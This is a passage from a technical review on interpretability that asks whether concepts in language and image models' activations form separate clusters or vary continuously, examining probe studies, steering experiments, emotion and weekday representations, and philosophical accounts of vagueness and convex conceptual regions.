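With few-shot prompting, the peaks in the first half of the network were organised by the questions' subject, with related subjects close together in a hierarchy. In the fine-tuned models, the peaks there were less distinct and mixed different subjects. In the second half, the fine-tuned models' peaks corresponded more closely to the answers, while the peaks under few-shot prompting were less well defined.

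Few-shot prompting and fine-tuning often improve accuracy by similar amounts, so sharp answer peaks do not seem necessary for good performance. A language model's final step is linear, so whenever the model answers correctly, that answer is linearly decodable from the last activation, whether or not the answers form separate peaks.

### True and false statements by layer

Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, compared a probe with a simple geometric measure at every layer of three language models with seven or eight billion parameters each. He used four data sets of 400 items each, split about evenly between true and false statements or answers. The models processed supplied answers rather than generating their own, and he recorded the activation at each answer's last token.

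The best linear probe for each model and data set had an AUROC between 0.904 and 1.000 on held-out items. The geometric measure, called the separation ratio, is the distance between the two class means divided by the average spread within the classes. It needs no trained classifier. For two classes with equal spread, it equals 2 divided by the Davies-Bouldin index, so it measures how compact the classes are relative to the distance between them.

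Aiersilan writes that the ratio levels off at the depth where the probes do best, and he takes this as confirmation that the separation is a property of the activations themselves. But in his appendix, the layer with the highest ratio often differs from the layer with the best probe. The table below lists the best probe layer first and the highest-ratio layer second. Llama and Mistral have 32 layers and Qwen has 28. Layer 0 is the input to the first layer.

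| Data set | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 13, 14 | 16, 0 | 19, 19 |
| HaluEval-QA (answers with a supporting text) | 15, 32 | 18, 0 | 19, 0 |
| FEVER (claims checked against Wikipedia) | 17, 0 | 14, 0 | 20, 0 |
| Synthetic facts | 32, 12 | 18, 14 | 17, 18 |

Small differences between layers mean little, because each test set had only about 80 items and several layers were almost equally good. On the synthetic facts, many later layers had nearly perfect scores, so the choice of best layer is arbitrary. But in six of the twelve cases the ratio is highest at layer 0. There, the activation depends only on the last token, because attention has not yet brought in information from earlier tokens. If false answers more often ended with a full stop, for example, the class means would differ at layer 0 even though the model had not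 yet processed the claim. Aiersilan also attributes these early peaks to token identity rather than truth.

He describes the classes as forming distinct clusters in t-SNE plots of TruthfulQA for Llama and Qwen. But the probe's results for Llama, an AUROC of 0.914 and an accuracy of 82.5 per cent, fit a single cloud at least as well. Two equal bell curves with means 1.9 standard deviations apart would give the same AUROC and an accuracy of 83 per cent, and their sum would have only one peak.

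Two distinct clouds with some answers in the wrong cloud would usually give a different combination of accuracy and AUROC. Suppose 82.5 per cent of each class is in its own cloud and the probe's score is unrelated to truth within a cloud. A true answer then scores above a false one 82.5 per cent of the time (counting ties as half), so the AUROC equals the accuracy. An AUROC well above the accuracy suggests that the answers form a continuum along the probe's direction, although it could also arise if the probe ranks true answers above false ones within each cloud.

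On HaluEval-QA, by contrast, Llama's AUROC is 0.998 and its accuracy is 97.9 per cent. These figures match two bell curves about four standard deviations apart, which would have two clear peaks. The same model may therefore represent true and false answers as one cloud in one data set and as two in another. However, other language models wrote the false answers in HaluEval-QA, and the prompt includes a text that supports the correct answer, so the two peaks could reflect writing style or agreement with that text as much as truth.

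### "Linearly separable clusters" of scientific topics

*Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) examines how 11 language models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to a Mistral model with 24 billion, represent scientific abstracts from six fields, including physics, mathematics and computer science. The researchers write that texts from different fields form "linearly separable clusters" that become sharper in deeper layers.

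Their main evidence comes from a hard-margin support vector machine, a linear classifier that finds the hyperplane with the widest margin between two sets and allows almost no errors. They fitted one to the activations for each of the 15 pairs of fields at every layer, using the last token of each abstract. Average accuracy rose with depth and came close to 100 per cent in the final layers. Computer science and electrical engineering were usually the only pair that the classifier could not separate perfectly.

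The classifier could divide most pairs without error, but it could do the same with the two halves of an evenly filled strip. A margin that stayed wide as the researchers added more abstracts would be better evidence of separate clusters than accuracy, because the margin would shrink towards zero in a continuous cloud.

Perfect separation is also easier to achieve in larger models because their activations have more dimensions. Saglam and colleagues excluded two fields with fewer than 4,000 abstracts because some models have more dimensions than that, which would make separation trivial. This suggests that they measured accuracy on the same abstracts they used to fit the classifier, since having fewer abstracts than dimensions would not guarantee high accuracy on new ones.

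The cutoff is too lenient by Cover's formula. Two fields with 4,000 abstracts each would provide 8,000 points, and a hyperplane in the largest model's 5,120 dimensions can separate almost any random labelling of that many points. The largest fields had up to 20,000 abstracts. Two fields of that size have far too many points for a random labelling to be separable, so perfect separation between them shows that the activations carry information about the field.

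The choice of abstracts matters even more for the claim about clusters. The researchers removed every abstract listed under more than one field to keep the categories distinct. These papers, such as work on the physics of living cells, are the most likely to lie between two fields. Even if the remaining abstracts left an empty region between physics and biology, the removed ones might fill it. Adding them back and plotting their activations would be a simple way to check.

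Other results in the paper have a similar limitation. Prompts with the instruction "Think step by step" were even easier to separate from the same questions without it. But the instruction was either present or absent, so the inputs already formed two groups before the model processed them.

Saglam and colleagues also illustrate clusters of harmless and harmful prompts in a diagram based on Wasserstein distances, which measure how far one set of points would have to move to match another. Two halves of an unbroken cloud would also be some distance apart by this measure.

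The researchers tested how far the separation depends on specialist vocabulary by masking words, starting with the rarest. Most pairs of fields remained highly separable until the words below the 50th or 60th percentile of frequency were masked, but computer science and electrical engineering stopped being separable at the 10th percentile. This is good evidence that the models represent a text's field through more than a few technical terms, but it shows whether a linear classifier can tell the fields apart, not whether they form clusters.

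### The results side by side

| Study | Probe result | Cluster result | Sense of "cluster" tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaloglou and colleagues | 78–96% accuracy on six sets of image classes | Silhouette and Davies-Bouldin follow accuracy (R² above 0.98); K-means 42–55% accurate | Compact groups; groups found by K-means |
| Cheang and colleagues, unassociated hallucinations | AUROC 0.92–0.93 | Silhouette 0.33–0.40 | Compact groups |
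| Cheang and colleagues, associated hallucinations | AUROC 0.63–0.69 | Silhouette about 0.00 | Compact groups |
| Nguyen and Kornblith | Accuracy rises almost steadily with depth | Match with classes fluctuates between layers | Groups found by agglomerative clustering |
| *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, ResNet152 | Accuracy rises steadily with depth | One peak at layer 34, two at layer 97, class peaks around layer 140 | Density modes |
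| Aiersilan | AUROC 0.90–1.00, usually best in the middle or later layers | Separation ratio highest at layer 0 in 6 of 12 cases | Compact groups |
| Saglam and colleagues | Most pairs of fields perfectly separable in the final layers | Inferred from the classifier's accuracy | None beyond linear separability |

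## Concepts that vary by degree

The networks compared so far mostly had to distinguish categories, such as physics and biology. The sentiment of film reviews ranges from loathing to delight with no natural break, and there are three main accounts of how a network could represent such a property.

On the straight account, a review's activation includes *z* times a fixed vector, where *z* is how favourable the review is, so each step up the scale moves the activation by the same amount in the same direction. On the curved account, the activations follow a manifold that keeps them in order from worst to best but changes direction along the way. On the regional account, the activations lie in overlapping regions, perhaps one for scathing reviews and another for lukewarm ones. Each region has its own centre and directions of variation, so scathing reviews may differ from one another in different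 ways than lukewarm ones do.

Continuity and straightness are separate properties of a representation. A representation is continuous if small changes in the concept produce small changes in the activation, with no gap anywhere along the range. It is straight if equal changes in the concept move the activation by equal amounts in one direction. Points that evenly fill a semicircle are continuous but curved, so evidence against a single direction is not evidence for separate clusters. Three tight clusters spaced equally along a line are straight but have gaps between them, so finding a direction that fits the concept well does not show that the concept is graded.

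| Account | What a linear probe should be able to read | What would count against the account |
|---|---|---|
| Straight direction | The concept's strength, and whether it exceeds any threshold | A linear probe that picks out middling cases from both extremes |
| Curved manifold | The strength, unless the curve doubles back too far, and often the middling cases too | Intermediate inputs that land in a few fixed places and leave the rest of the curve empty |
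| Overlapping regions | Membership of a region, if its centre lies in a suitable place | One set of directions that describes all the activations as well as separate local sets do |

### Preferences along a straight direction

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that tracks how much a language model prefers a task. They gave Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, including maths problems, everyday requests and harmful ones, and recorded which task the model chose to complete. From these choices they estimated each task's utility, a number that is higher for tasks the model tends to choose. They then fitted a linear probe to predict the utility from the activation at the end of the task's prompt, using 4,000 tasks to fit it, 1,000 to set the penalty on large weights and 1,000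 to test it.

On new tasks, the correlation between predicted and measured utility was about 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. When the researchers excluded a whole topic from the fitting and tested the probe on it, the correlations were about 0.83 and 0.87. Both probes did better than one fitted to a separate text-embedding model, which represents what a task is about but not how much Gemma or Qwen prefers it.

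The probe's scores also changed when Gemma's preferences did. By default, harmful tasks scored 4.52 lower than harmless tasks on the same topics. When Gemma was prompted to play an evil character, the harmful tasks scored 1.15 higher. The scores from the text-embedding model did not reverse.

To test whether the direction affects choices, Gilg and colleagues added it to the activations for the first task's words and subtracted it from the activations for the second task's words. At layer 23 of Gemma, the probability of choosing the first task rose from about 0.01 to about 0.99 as the change went from −6 to +6 per cent of the average activation's length. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

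This is strong evidence that a linear direction carries much of the information about preference and that Gemma's choices depend on it, but weaker evidence that preferences vary continuously. If the utilities formed two equal groups with means 3.5 standard deviations apart, such as harmful and harmless tasks, a probe that recognised only a task's group would still have a correlation of 0.87 with them. The estimated utilities can't rule this out, because the estimation method places every task on a continuous scale whether or not preferences fall into groups. The effect of steering is gradual when averaged over 150 pairs of tasks, but that average could rise smoothly even if the choice in each pair flipped suddenly at its own threshold.

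Another result does suggest that there are no clusters along this direction. The researchers applied the same probe to 500 true and 500 false statements, and the average scores differed by 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.3 in Qwen. If the scores for true and false statements follow bell curves of equal width, these differences are too small for the combined scores to have two peaks.

### Why a curve can still give a good linear readout

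Suppose reviews are spread evenly along a semicircle, from the worst at one end to the best at the other. Let θ be a review's angle from the midpoint, running from −90 to 90 degrees. A linear probe can read the position along the diameter, which is proportional to sin θ. This puts the reviews in the right order and predicts θ with an *R*² of about 0.99. If the curve continued into a full circle, the *R*² would fall to 0.61, because the best and worst reviews would be next to each other. A linear probe can therefore be accurate even when the representation is strongly curved.

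The bend appears in a second direction, perpendicular to the diameter. Distance from the diameter is proportional to cos θ, so it is greatest for middling reviews and zero at both ends. A linear probe can therefore separate the middling reviews from the rest, as with the arc of three clusters described earlier.

*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) introduces the Manifold Probe, which searches for such directions. An ordinary regression probe has a fixed target, such as a song's release year. The Manifold Probe also searches for functions of the year that the activations predict well. With *z* as the year and *h* as the activation, the method works in two stages.

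1. It chooses a function *f*, weights *w* and a constant *b* to minimise the average of (*f*(*z*) − *w*·*h* − *b*)². The function must have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, because otherwise a function equal to zero everywhere would fit perfectly. Penalties discourage large weights and sharp bends in *f*. The method then finds the next most predictable function that is uncorrelated with the first, and continues in this way.
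2. For each function *f*ₖ, it fits a regression in the other direction, predicting the activation from *f*ₖ(*z*). This gives a vector *u*ₖ that describes how the activation moves as *f*ₖ rises. The estimated curve is φ(*z*) = *u*₁*f*₁(*z*) + *u*₂*f*₂(*z*) + …

On the semicircle, the first two functions would be sin θ and cos θ, or mixtures of them, up to a constant and a scale factor. On a straight line, the first function would be the concept itself, and no second function would predict new data better than a constant.

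Modell applied the method to Llama 2-7b with 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, using half to fit the probe and half to test it. Each input was a creator and title, such as "Queen's Bohemian Rhapsody". The most predictable function of the release date was very close to the date itself, which fits earlier findings that a linear probe can predict the year. Several other functions of the date were also predictable. Modell rotated the five most predictable functions at layer 16 so that each was concentrated on as few years as possible. The rotated functions roughly corresponded to decades, with *R*² values of 0.34 to 0.44 on the test data.

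The results for 17,381 places in the United States were similar. Many of the rotated functions were concentrated on single states, and the most predictable function of location was easier to predict than latitude or longitude. Adding points from the time curve to the activations made Llama give release years closer to the chosen ones, so the curve also seems to affect the model's behaviour.

Several independent functions of the year would not be predictable if Llama represented dates only along one straight line. However, *R*² values below 0.5 mean that the decades overlap a good deal. Modell's statistical model also assumes that the date is independent of everything else in the activation. That is doubtful for music because a song's genre is correlated with its decade, so a function that seems to pick out the 1990s may partly reflect the genres popular then.

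The results don't rule out clusters either. If each decade or state had its own cluster, the activations would also predict functions concentrated on decades and states. The method would still draw a smooth curve or surface through them, because it penalises sharp bends. A test could compare two towns on opposite sides of a state border with two towns the same distance apart within one state. The activations for the cross-border pair should differ more if Llama represents each state as a cluster, and about as much if it represents places on a continuous surface.

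### Whether anything lies between the points

Researchers have described many such shapes in language models, including helices for numbers and a ring for the days of the week, but usually from only a few values of each concept. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), for example, fits a smooth curve through the average activation for each value of a concept, so the curve between those averages is interpolated.

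Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether the weekday ring is continuous, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. Their experiment resembles Olah's proposal to check where a model places "midnight on Tuesday". They gave the model sentences that combined 22 clock times with each of the seven days. Early times moved the activation towards the previous day and late times towards the next, as expected if the ring were continuous. But they moved it by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

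The time of day varied mainly along a direction almost at right angles to the ring. When the researchers moved activations along that direction, the model's predicted time changed by one to two hours. Moving them equally far along the ring, halfway to the next day, changed it by about a minute.

When sentences expressed uncertainty about the day, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activations stayed roughly in line with one day or the other, so they did not fill the space between days either. They moved towards the centre of the ring as the stated confidence in the two days became more even.

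In ordinary web text, the activations for the seven days overlapped heavily. The typical scatter around each day's average was 0.65 of the ring's radius, and neighbouring averages were 0.90 apart. If the scatter is round and bell-shaped, neighbouring averages are about two standard deviations apart, roughly the distance at which two peaks merge into one. Gupta and colleagues then made seven versions of each excerpt, one for every day, and subtracted their average activation from each version's. The scatter fell to 0.23, which would put neighbouring days more than five standard deviations apart, and seven clear clusters appeared. The preceding text had been shifting all seven days together, which hid the clusters. A single cloud in the raw activations is therefore weak evidence that a concept is continuous.

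Weekdays are discrete, and Gupta and colleagues leave continuously varying concepts such as colour for future work. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports finding curves for colour and temperature along which a model's outputs change smoothly. Smooth outputs alone don't establish continuity, because Gupta and colleagues also saw them for weekdays when they changed activations close to the model's output. When they changed activations at layer 2, the later layers responded in steps.

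### Regions with their own directions

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, describe activations with a mixture of factor analyzers, a statistical model from the 1990s. It treats the activations as coming from *K* overlapping bell-shaped regions. An activation from region *k* has the form

*h* = μₖ + *W*ₖ*s* + ε

where μₖ is the region's centroid, or centre. The columns of *W*ₖ are a few directions along which activations in that region tend to vary, *s* gives the position along them, and ε is the remaining noise. For a region of film reviews, the centroid might represent reviews in general, while the local directions distinguish praise from criticism or comedies from thrillers.

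The model assigns an activation by degrees. Region *k* takes a share of the responsibility for it equal to

*R*ₖ(*h*) = πₖ*p*ₖ(*h*) / Σⱼ πⱼ*p*ⱼ(*h*)

where *p*ₖ(*h*) is the density of region *k* at that point and πₖ is the proportion of all activations that the region supplies. The shape of a region matters as well as its distance. Suppose two equally common regions lie in a plane. One is long and thin, with standard deviations of 5 and 1, and the other is round, with a standard deviation of 1. A point five units from the first centroid along its long axis, and three units from the second, belongs 92 per cent to the first. K-means would assign it to the second because that centroid is closer.

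Shafran and colleagues fitted mixtures to 100 million activations at each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, each with ten local directions. Some regions were narrow, such as one for the word "National", whose local directions distinguished historic registers, sports leagues and committees. Others were broad, such as one for genres of fiction, with directions for fantasy, television and spy stories. As the number of regions grew, they became mostly narrow in Gemma, but most were still broad in Llama with 32,000 regions.

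A concept often covered several neighbouring regions. Emotion, for example, covered a neighbourhood with separate regions for happiness, surprise and other emotions. Shafran and colleagues used a language model to judge whether the three nearest neighbours of each of 670 regions shared its theme. At least one neighbour did for 61 per cent of the regions, at least two for 36 per cent and all three for 20 per cent.

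They compared the mixtures with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which use a single dictionary of directions for the whole space. One comparison measured localisation, or how well a method isolates the part of an activation that holds a particular variable. To test this, researchers change that part and check whether the model's answer changes as it should. The variables were a place's continent, country and language, and the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. The table also includes principal component analysis (PCA), which uses the directions along which the activations vary most.

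| Model | Variable | SAE | PCA | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Continent | 71.7 | 70.0 | 85.7 |
| Gemma | Language | 58.9 | 56.0 | 64.0 |
| Gemma | Country | 56.1 | 53.0 | 60.0 |
| Gemma | Multiple-choice position | 64.9 | 77.9 | 80.2 |
| Llama | Continent | 70.6 | 74.0 | 81.6 |
| Llama | Language | 56.8 | 57.0 | 67.3 |
| Llama | Country | 57.6 | 54.0 | 62.8 |
| Llama | Multiple-choice position | 65.6 | 74.3 | 70.5 |

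The mixtures beat the SAEs on all eight tests. They had some advantage, because Shafran and colleagues fitted them to the benchmark's training examples and took the SAE scores from earlier work. The best supervised method beat the mixtures on six of the eight tests.

The researchers steered the models either by moving activations part of the way towards a region's centroid or by adding an SAE feature's direction. A language model graded the text for fluency and for how well it expressed the intended concept. Using centroids roughly doubled the median score on Gemma and raised it by about a third on Llama, although it worked less well at layer 8 of Llama. Describing the concept in the prompt worked better than either method.

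### Real clusters or tiles on a continuum

These results show that regions are a useful description, but they do not show that sparser areas separate the regions. The researcher chooses the number of regions, and a mixture with enough of them can approximate almost any smooth distribution. For example, on the evenly filled line of twelve units, a mixture of four regions would place its centroids near 1.5, 4.5, 7.5 and 10.5, and a mixture of eight would split each region in two. Each centroid would summarize its segment reasonably well even though the line has no gaps.

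The fitted mixtures behave somewhat like this. Adding regions made each one narrower without consistently improving steering, and Shafran and colleagues suggest that the extra regions may mainly divide broad concepts. At layer 6 of Gemma, the reconstruction error fell from 1.10 with 1,000 regions to 0.90 with 8,000 and 0.80 with 32,000, or about 6 per cent for each doubling. It never levelled off suddenly, which would have suggested a natural number of clusters. However, a hierarchy of real clusters could produce the same pattern, since each large cluster would split into smaller ones.

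The result also depends on where the algorithm starts. The average distance between centroids was about 144 when the researchers started from randomly chosen activations and about 108 when they started from K-means. Well-separated clusters should make the result less sensitive to the starting point, but the algorithm can get stuck in a poor solution even when the clusters are real.

The localisation results do not require separate regions. On the three place variables, a single factor analyzer covering the whole space did as well as the mixture. On the multiple-choice task it scored only about 35 per cent, which Shafran and colleagues interpret as evidence that more complex variables need local directions. But the single analyzer had only as many directions as one region of the mixture. PCA, which also uses one set of directions everywhere, came within three points of the mixture on Gemma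 and beat it on Llama.

Successful steering is also compatible with a continuum. A centroid is an average of real activations, so moving towards it keeps the activation close to values the network normally produces. The same would be true of the average of one segment of a continuous cloud of activations.

The responsibilities could help decide between the two possibilities. If the regions are separate clusters, nearly every activation should belong almost wholly to one of them. If they tile a continuous line, with each region's spread matched to its segment, no region will have more than 95 per cent of the responsibility for about half of the points. Sharp assignments are harder to interpret because they can also occur on a continuum. If the local directions leave out the direction of the continuum, the model treats movement along it as unlikely noise and switches abruptly between regions.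 A more direct test would be to check whether the density of new activations dips between the centroids of two neighbouring regions.

### Emotion as categories or dimensions

Emotion is a hard case because psychologists disagree about whether it is graded. Some treat emotions as distinct categories, such as Paul Ekman's list of anger, surprise, disgust, enjoyment, fear and sadness. Others treat them as positions in a continuous space, usually with one axis for valence (how pleasant) and another for arousal (how intense or energetic). A model trained on human writing could have learned either structure, or both.

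In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found signs of both in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. To get a vector for each emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories and subtracted the mean of all the emotions. They also removed the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral text.

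The axis along which these vectors varied most accounted for 26 per cent of the variance and correlated with human ratings of valence at 0.81. The second axis accounted for 15 per cent and correlated with ratings of arousal at 0.66. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports similar correlations for valence, 0.83 and 0.76, in two open models. Sofroniew and colleagues also used K-means to divide the same vectors into ten interpretable groups. One contained joy, excitement and elation, another sadness, grief and melancholy, and another anger, hostility and frustration.

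The axes and the groups describe the same 171 points, and the two findings are compatible. Each vector is an average over 1,200 stories, so it can't show whether the stories about fear form a separate cluster or blend gradually into those about nervousness. The two axes leave 59 per cent of the variance unexplained. This suggests that emotion takes up more than two dimensions, but it isn't evidence that emotion forms clusters in the others.

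An earlier study, *Emotions Where Art Thou* (Reichman, Avsian and Heck, 2025), used individual neutral sentences that a language model had rewritten to express particular emotions. It identified the main axes along which Llama 3.1 8B's activations varied. The first resembled valence, the second resembled dominance, or a sense of control, and the fourth may correspond to arousal. The order of the emotions along the first three axes was similar from layer to layer, with average rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.87. In a t-SNE plot, the emotions formed what the researchers call "distinguishable, partially overlapping clusters".

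Reichman and colleagues also found that most individual neurons could distinguish emotions well. They compare this with constructionist theories in neuroscience, which hold that emotions arise from processes spread across the brain rather than each having its own region. This finding concerns which neurons carry the information, and a concept could form separate clusters or vary smoothly whether it involves every neuron or only one.

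Neither study can show which of the three accounts is correct. Both used texts written to express one named emotion, so they may have left out the mixed and mild cases that would fall between categories. The evidence for clusters comes from K-means and t-SNE, both of which can produce groups from continuous data. The evidence for axes is equally consistent with clusters, because separate groups can be arranged in order of pleasantness, just as the seven weekday clusters are arranged in a ring.

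Comments that people wrote for their own reasons are a better test. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (Iyer, Koyejo and Shani, 2026) used K-means to group seven language models' activations on 36,308 Reddit comments, each labelled with one of 27 emotions or as neutral. The silhouette score was highest with two groups in every model. These corresponded roughly to positive and negative emotion, matching the labels with a balanced accuracy of 78 to 84 per cent. Adjusted mutual information between the groups and the 28 labels never exceeded 0.21, although linear probes could still recover much of the finer detail.

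The 28 emotions therefore seem to be partly decodable without forming 28 clusters. For example, comments labelled as fear often fell in the same group as comments labelled as nervousness. The preference for two groups does not show that positive and negative emotions form two clusters, because K-means split the elongated cloud simulated by Pinto and colleagues in the same way. Iyer and colleagues also excluded the 16 per cent of comments that did not have exactly one label, and comments with two or more emotions are the most likely to lie between categories.

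In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) trained a linear probe for each pair of emotions and used the probe's accuracy as the distance between them. In Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, the emotions formed a rough V, with neutral at the point and positive and negative emotions along the two arms. Some psychologists expect this shape because strongly pleasant and strongly unpleasant emotions both tend to be intense. Choi and Weber conclude that the arrangement is modestly curved but that straight directions approximate it well.

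They justify their measure by saying that high accuracy means two emotions form well-separated clusters of activations, which is the inference in dispute. Accuracy is also a poor measure of distance because it can't rise above 100 per cent, so once most pairs are easy to separate, nearly all emotions appear equally far apart. Choi and Weber obtained similar results with a distance that does not use probes, so the V is probably not an artefact. But each point in the V again represents a whole category of emotion, and the curve between the points is interpolated.

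Stories can be used to look for intermediate activations, because their mood changes as they go on. *Meandering on Manifolds*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, tracks Llama 3.1 8B's activations at the end of each sentence of a short story and describes them as wandering along a curved surface of emotions. If the activations often fall between those typical of, say, sadness and happiness, that would support a continuum. However, the researchers fitted the surface to these same activations, and a path drawn from sentence to sentence looks connected even if the activations jump between clusters.

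The most promising test in these studies is a small one by Sofroniew and colleagues. They wrote a prompt in which someone has taken Tylenol and varied only the dose, from safe to life-threatening. The strength of the emotion vectors in Claude's activations changed with the dose. As with reviews of intermediate strength, a gradual rise over many doses would be evidence against separate clusters, at least for this prompt. A sudden jump would be harder to interpret, because the danger of an overdose has its own threshold. A jump would be better evidence that the model represents fear as a separate state if the prompt varied a quantity without a known threshold, such as the number of hours since a missing relative last called.

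## Whether a concept must form a cluster to be interpretable

Suppose the strength of fear in Claude's activations does rise smoothly with the dose of Tylenol. A probe could read that strength, but some people would still hesitate to call fear an interpretable concept, because nothing in the activations marks where fear begins. The best argument for this view has three premises.

1. To interpret a concept in a network is to say which inputs fall under it.
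2. To say which inputs fall under it, we need a boundary between those that do and those that don't.
3. If the boundary belongs to the network and not only to the researcher, it must run through empty space.

Each of the three claims is doubtful, but if all are true, a concept is interpretable only if a gap separates its cases from everything else.

### Quantities and vague words

Interpreting a concept means sorting inputs if the concept is a category, such as "photographs of dogs", but not if it is a quantity. Llama 2 has a direction that tracks the year a song came out, and we have interpreted that direction once we can say that the score along it rises with the year. We could replace the year with a series of categories, such as "released after 1990", but a smooth direction supports every cutoff. If the songs instead formed one tight cluster per decade, the concept would be less informative,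 because a probe could not tell 1991 from 1998.

Many ordinary words, such as "tall", also lack a sharp boundary, yet people still understand them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who is 1.8 metres tall. He is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, and no further investigation can settle whether he is tall.

The entry on vagueness in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains how this is possible. "Tall" means "whose height exceeds *t*", where the threshold *t* is left open. In the entry's example, *t* follows a bell curve centred on 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm, so the probability that a man counts as tall is 16 per cent at 175 cm, 50 per cent at 180 cm and 84 per cent at 185 cm.

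The word "tall" is informative even though it has no boundary. Hearing that a man is taller than 173 cm rules out every lower height, whereas hearing that he is tall only makes greater heights more likely. If men's heights follow a bell curve with a mean of 175 cm and a standard deviation of 7 cm, hearing that he is tall raises our estimate of his height from 175 to about 182 cm.

A logistic probe produces nearly the same S-shaped curve. If sentiment varies smoothly along a direction, the probe gives scathing reviews a probability near zero, delighted ones near one, and lukewarm ones something in between. We can interpret that output much as we interpret "tall", and a probability near one half is sensible for a borderline review.

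Some philosophers, known as epistemicists, think that "tall" has a sharp boundary and that we do not know where it is. Even if this controversial view is right, it does not support the requirement for clusters. If the boundary were at 180.3 cm, there would still be no gap around it, because many men are slightly shorter or slightly taller.

A gap between clusters makes a concept easier to label, although people can understand a concept such as "tall" without one. The sorites paradox illustrates this advantage. In one version, each man in a line is a millimetre taller than the one before, the first man is clearly short, and the last is clearly tall. If one millimetre never makes the difference between tall and not tall, the last man is not tall either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* describes such a series as ordered along the dimension that decides whether the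 word applies. If nobody were of middling height, the series would contain one large step, and any boundary within that step would sort the men the same way. Similarly, two researchers who study well-separated clusters will agree on the labels even if they draw slightly different boundaries.

### Boundaries through crowded regions

People often draw useful boundaries where there is no gap. In many countries adulthood begins at 18, although ages are spread continuously on both sides. A defender of the argument could reply that this is only a convention, and that interpretability researchers want to find the network's own boundaries.

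A network's decision boundary can pass through a region crowded with activations. Suppose a language model always outputs whichever of two words, "wonderful" or "awful", is more likely. It gives each word a linear score, and its output switches where the two scores are equal. That boundary is part of the network's computation, however many activations lie close to it. We can find it by gradually moving an activation until the output changes, but not by measuring the density of activations.

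A gap between clusters is one kind of evidence that a network represents a concept as a category, but a network can have a boundary without a gap.

### Clusters that people can name

The strongest positive case for clusters is the reverse probing method of Laina and colleagues, which tests whether human labels can predict the groups that K-means finds in a network's activations. It measures this with mutual information:

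*I*(group; labels) = *H*(group) − *H*(group | labels)

*H*(group) is the uncertainty about which group an image belongs to, and *H*(group | labels) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the image's labels. Laina and colleagues estimate the remaining uncertainty by training a linear classifier to predict the group from the labels and measuring its loss on new images. An imperfect classifier makes the remaining uncertainty look larger than it is, so on average this method underestimates how much the labels reduce the uncertainty.

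In their example of red and blue squares and circles, the four groups are equally common, so *H*(group) is 2 bits. Colour and shape together identify the group exactly, so the mutual information is also 2 bits. The classifier only has to output the group's number, so the groups' positions don't matter, and reverse probing works even on the XOR square, where each colour occupies two opposite corners. Laina and colleagues argue that such a network has the concept "red square" without having the concept "red".

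The researchers found similar combinations in image networks trained without labels. In one network, two groups matched the ImageNet label "French horn", and the classifier confused them. When they added labels from object detectors, including "person", the classifier confused the groups much less. The network had separated French horns by whether people appeared with them, a distinction that a probe for French horns would miss.

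Across networks, reverse probing scores correlated fairly strongly with linear probe accuracy, but the two measures ranked the networks differently. A network trained with the DINO method had higher linear accuracy than one trained with the OBoW method (75.3 versus 73.8 per cent), but lower normalised mutual information on reverse probing (68.7 versus 71.5).

This is good evidence that clusters can make a representation interpretable, but it does not show that they are necessary. A linear probe can also recognise each of the four groups, because one line can cut off any corner of a square. Laina and colleagues acknowledge that researchers could train a probe for every combination of labels, but most combinations are too rare to provide enough examples.

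Reverse probing can also give a perfect score when there are no clusters, because it measures how well human labels predict the groups, and people can label segments of a continuum. If reviews are spread evenly along the twelve-unit line, K-means with four groups divides the line into quarters. If people have labelled the same quarters "terrible", "poor", "good" and "excellent", the labels predict the groups exactly, and the mutual information is 2 bits, the same as for the four separate groups of shapes.

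### Convex regions that touch

The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors treats mental representations as points in a space with dimensions such as hue and size, and proposes that natural concepts occupy convex regions of it. A region is convex if every point on the straight line between two of its members also belongs to it. If red is convex, for example, any shade between two reds is also red. This standard does not require gaps between concepts. Balkenius and Gärdenfors (2016), in *Spaces in the Brain*, give colours, tastes and vowels as examples of such concepts.

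Convex regions can share a border. Suppose each colour word has a prototype, or best example, and we call every shade by the name of the nearest prototype. A shade *x* is closer to prototype *p* than to prototype *q* when

2(*q* − *p*)·*x* < ‖*q*‖² − ‖*p*‖²

The left side is a linear score, so this condition puts *x* on one side of a hyperplane. The region for *p* is where all such conditions hold, and any region bounded by hyperplanes in this way is convex. Together the regions fill the whole space, so red meets orange at a border with no gap between them.

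The theory also covers concepts that apply by degree. *From Conceptual Spaces to Quantum Concepts* (2024) defines a crisp concept as a convex set and a fuzzy concept as a function that gives each point a degree of membership. Among other requirements, the function must be quasi-concave, meaning that a point between two others never has a lower degree of membership than both. The curve for "tall" and the output of any logistic probe are quasi-concave.

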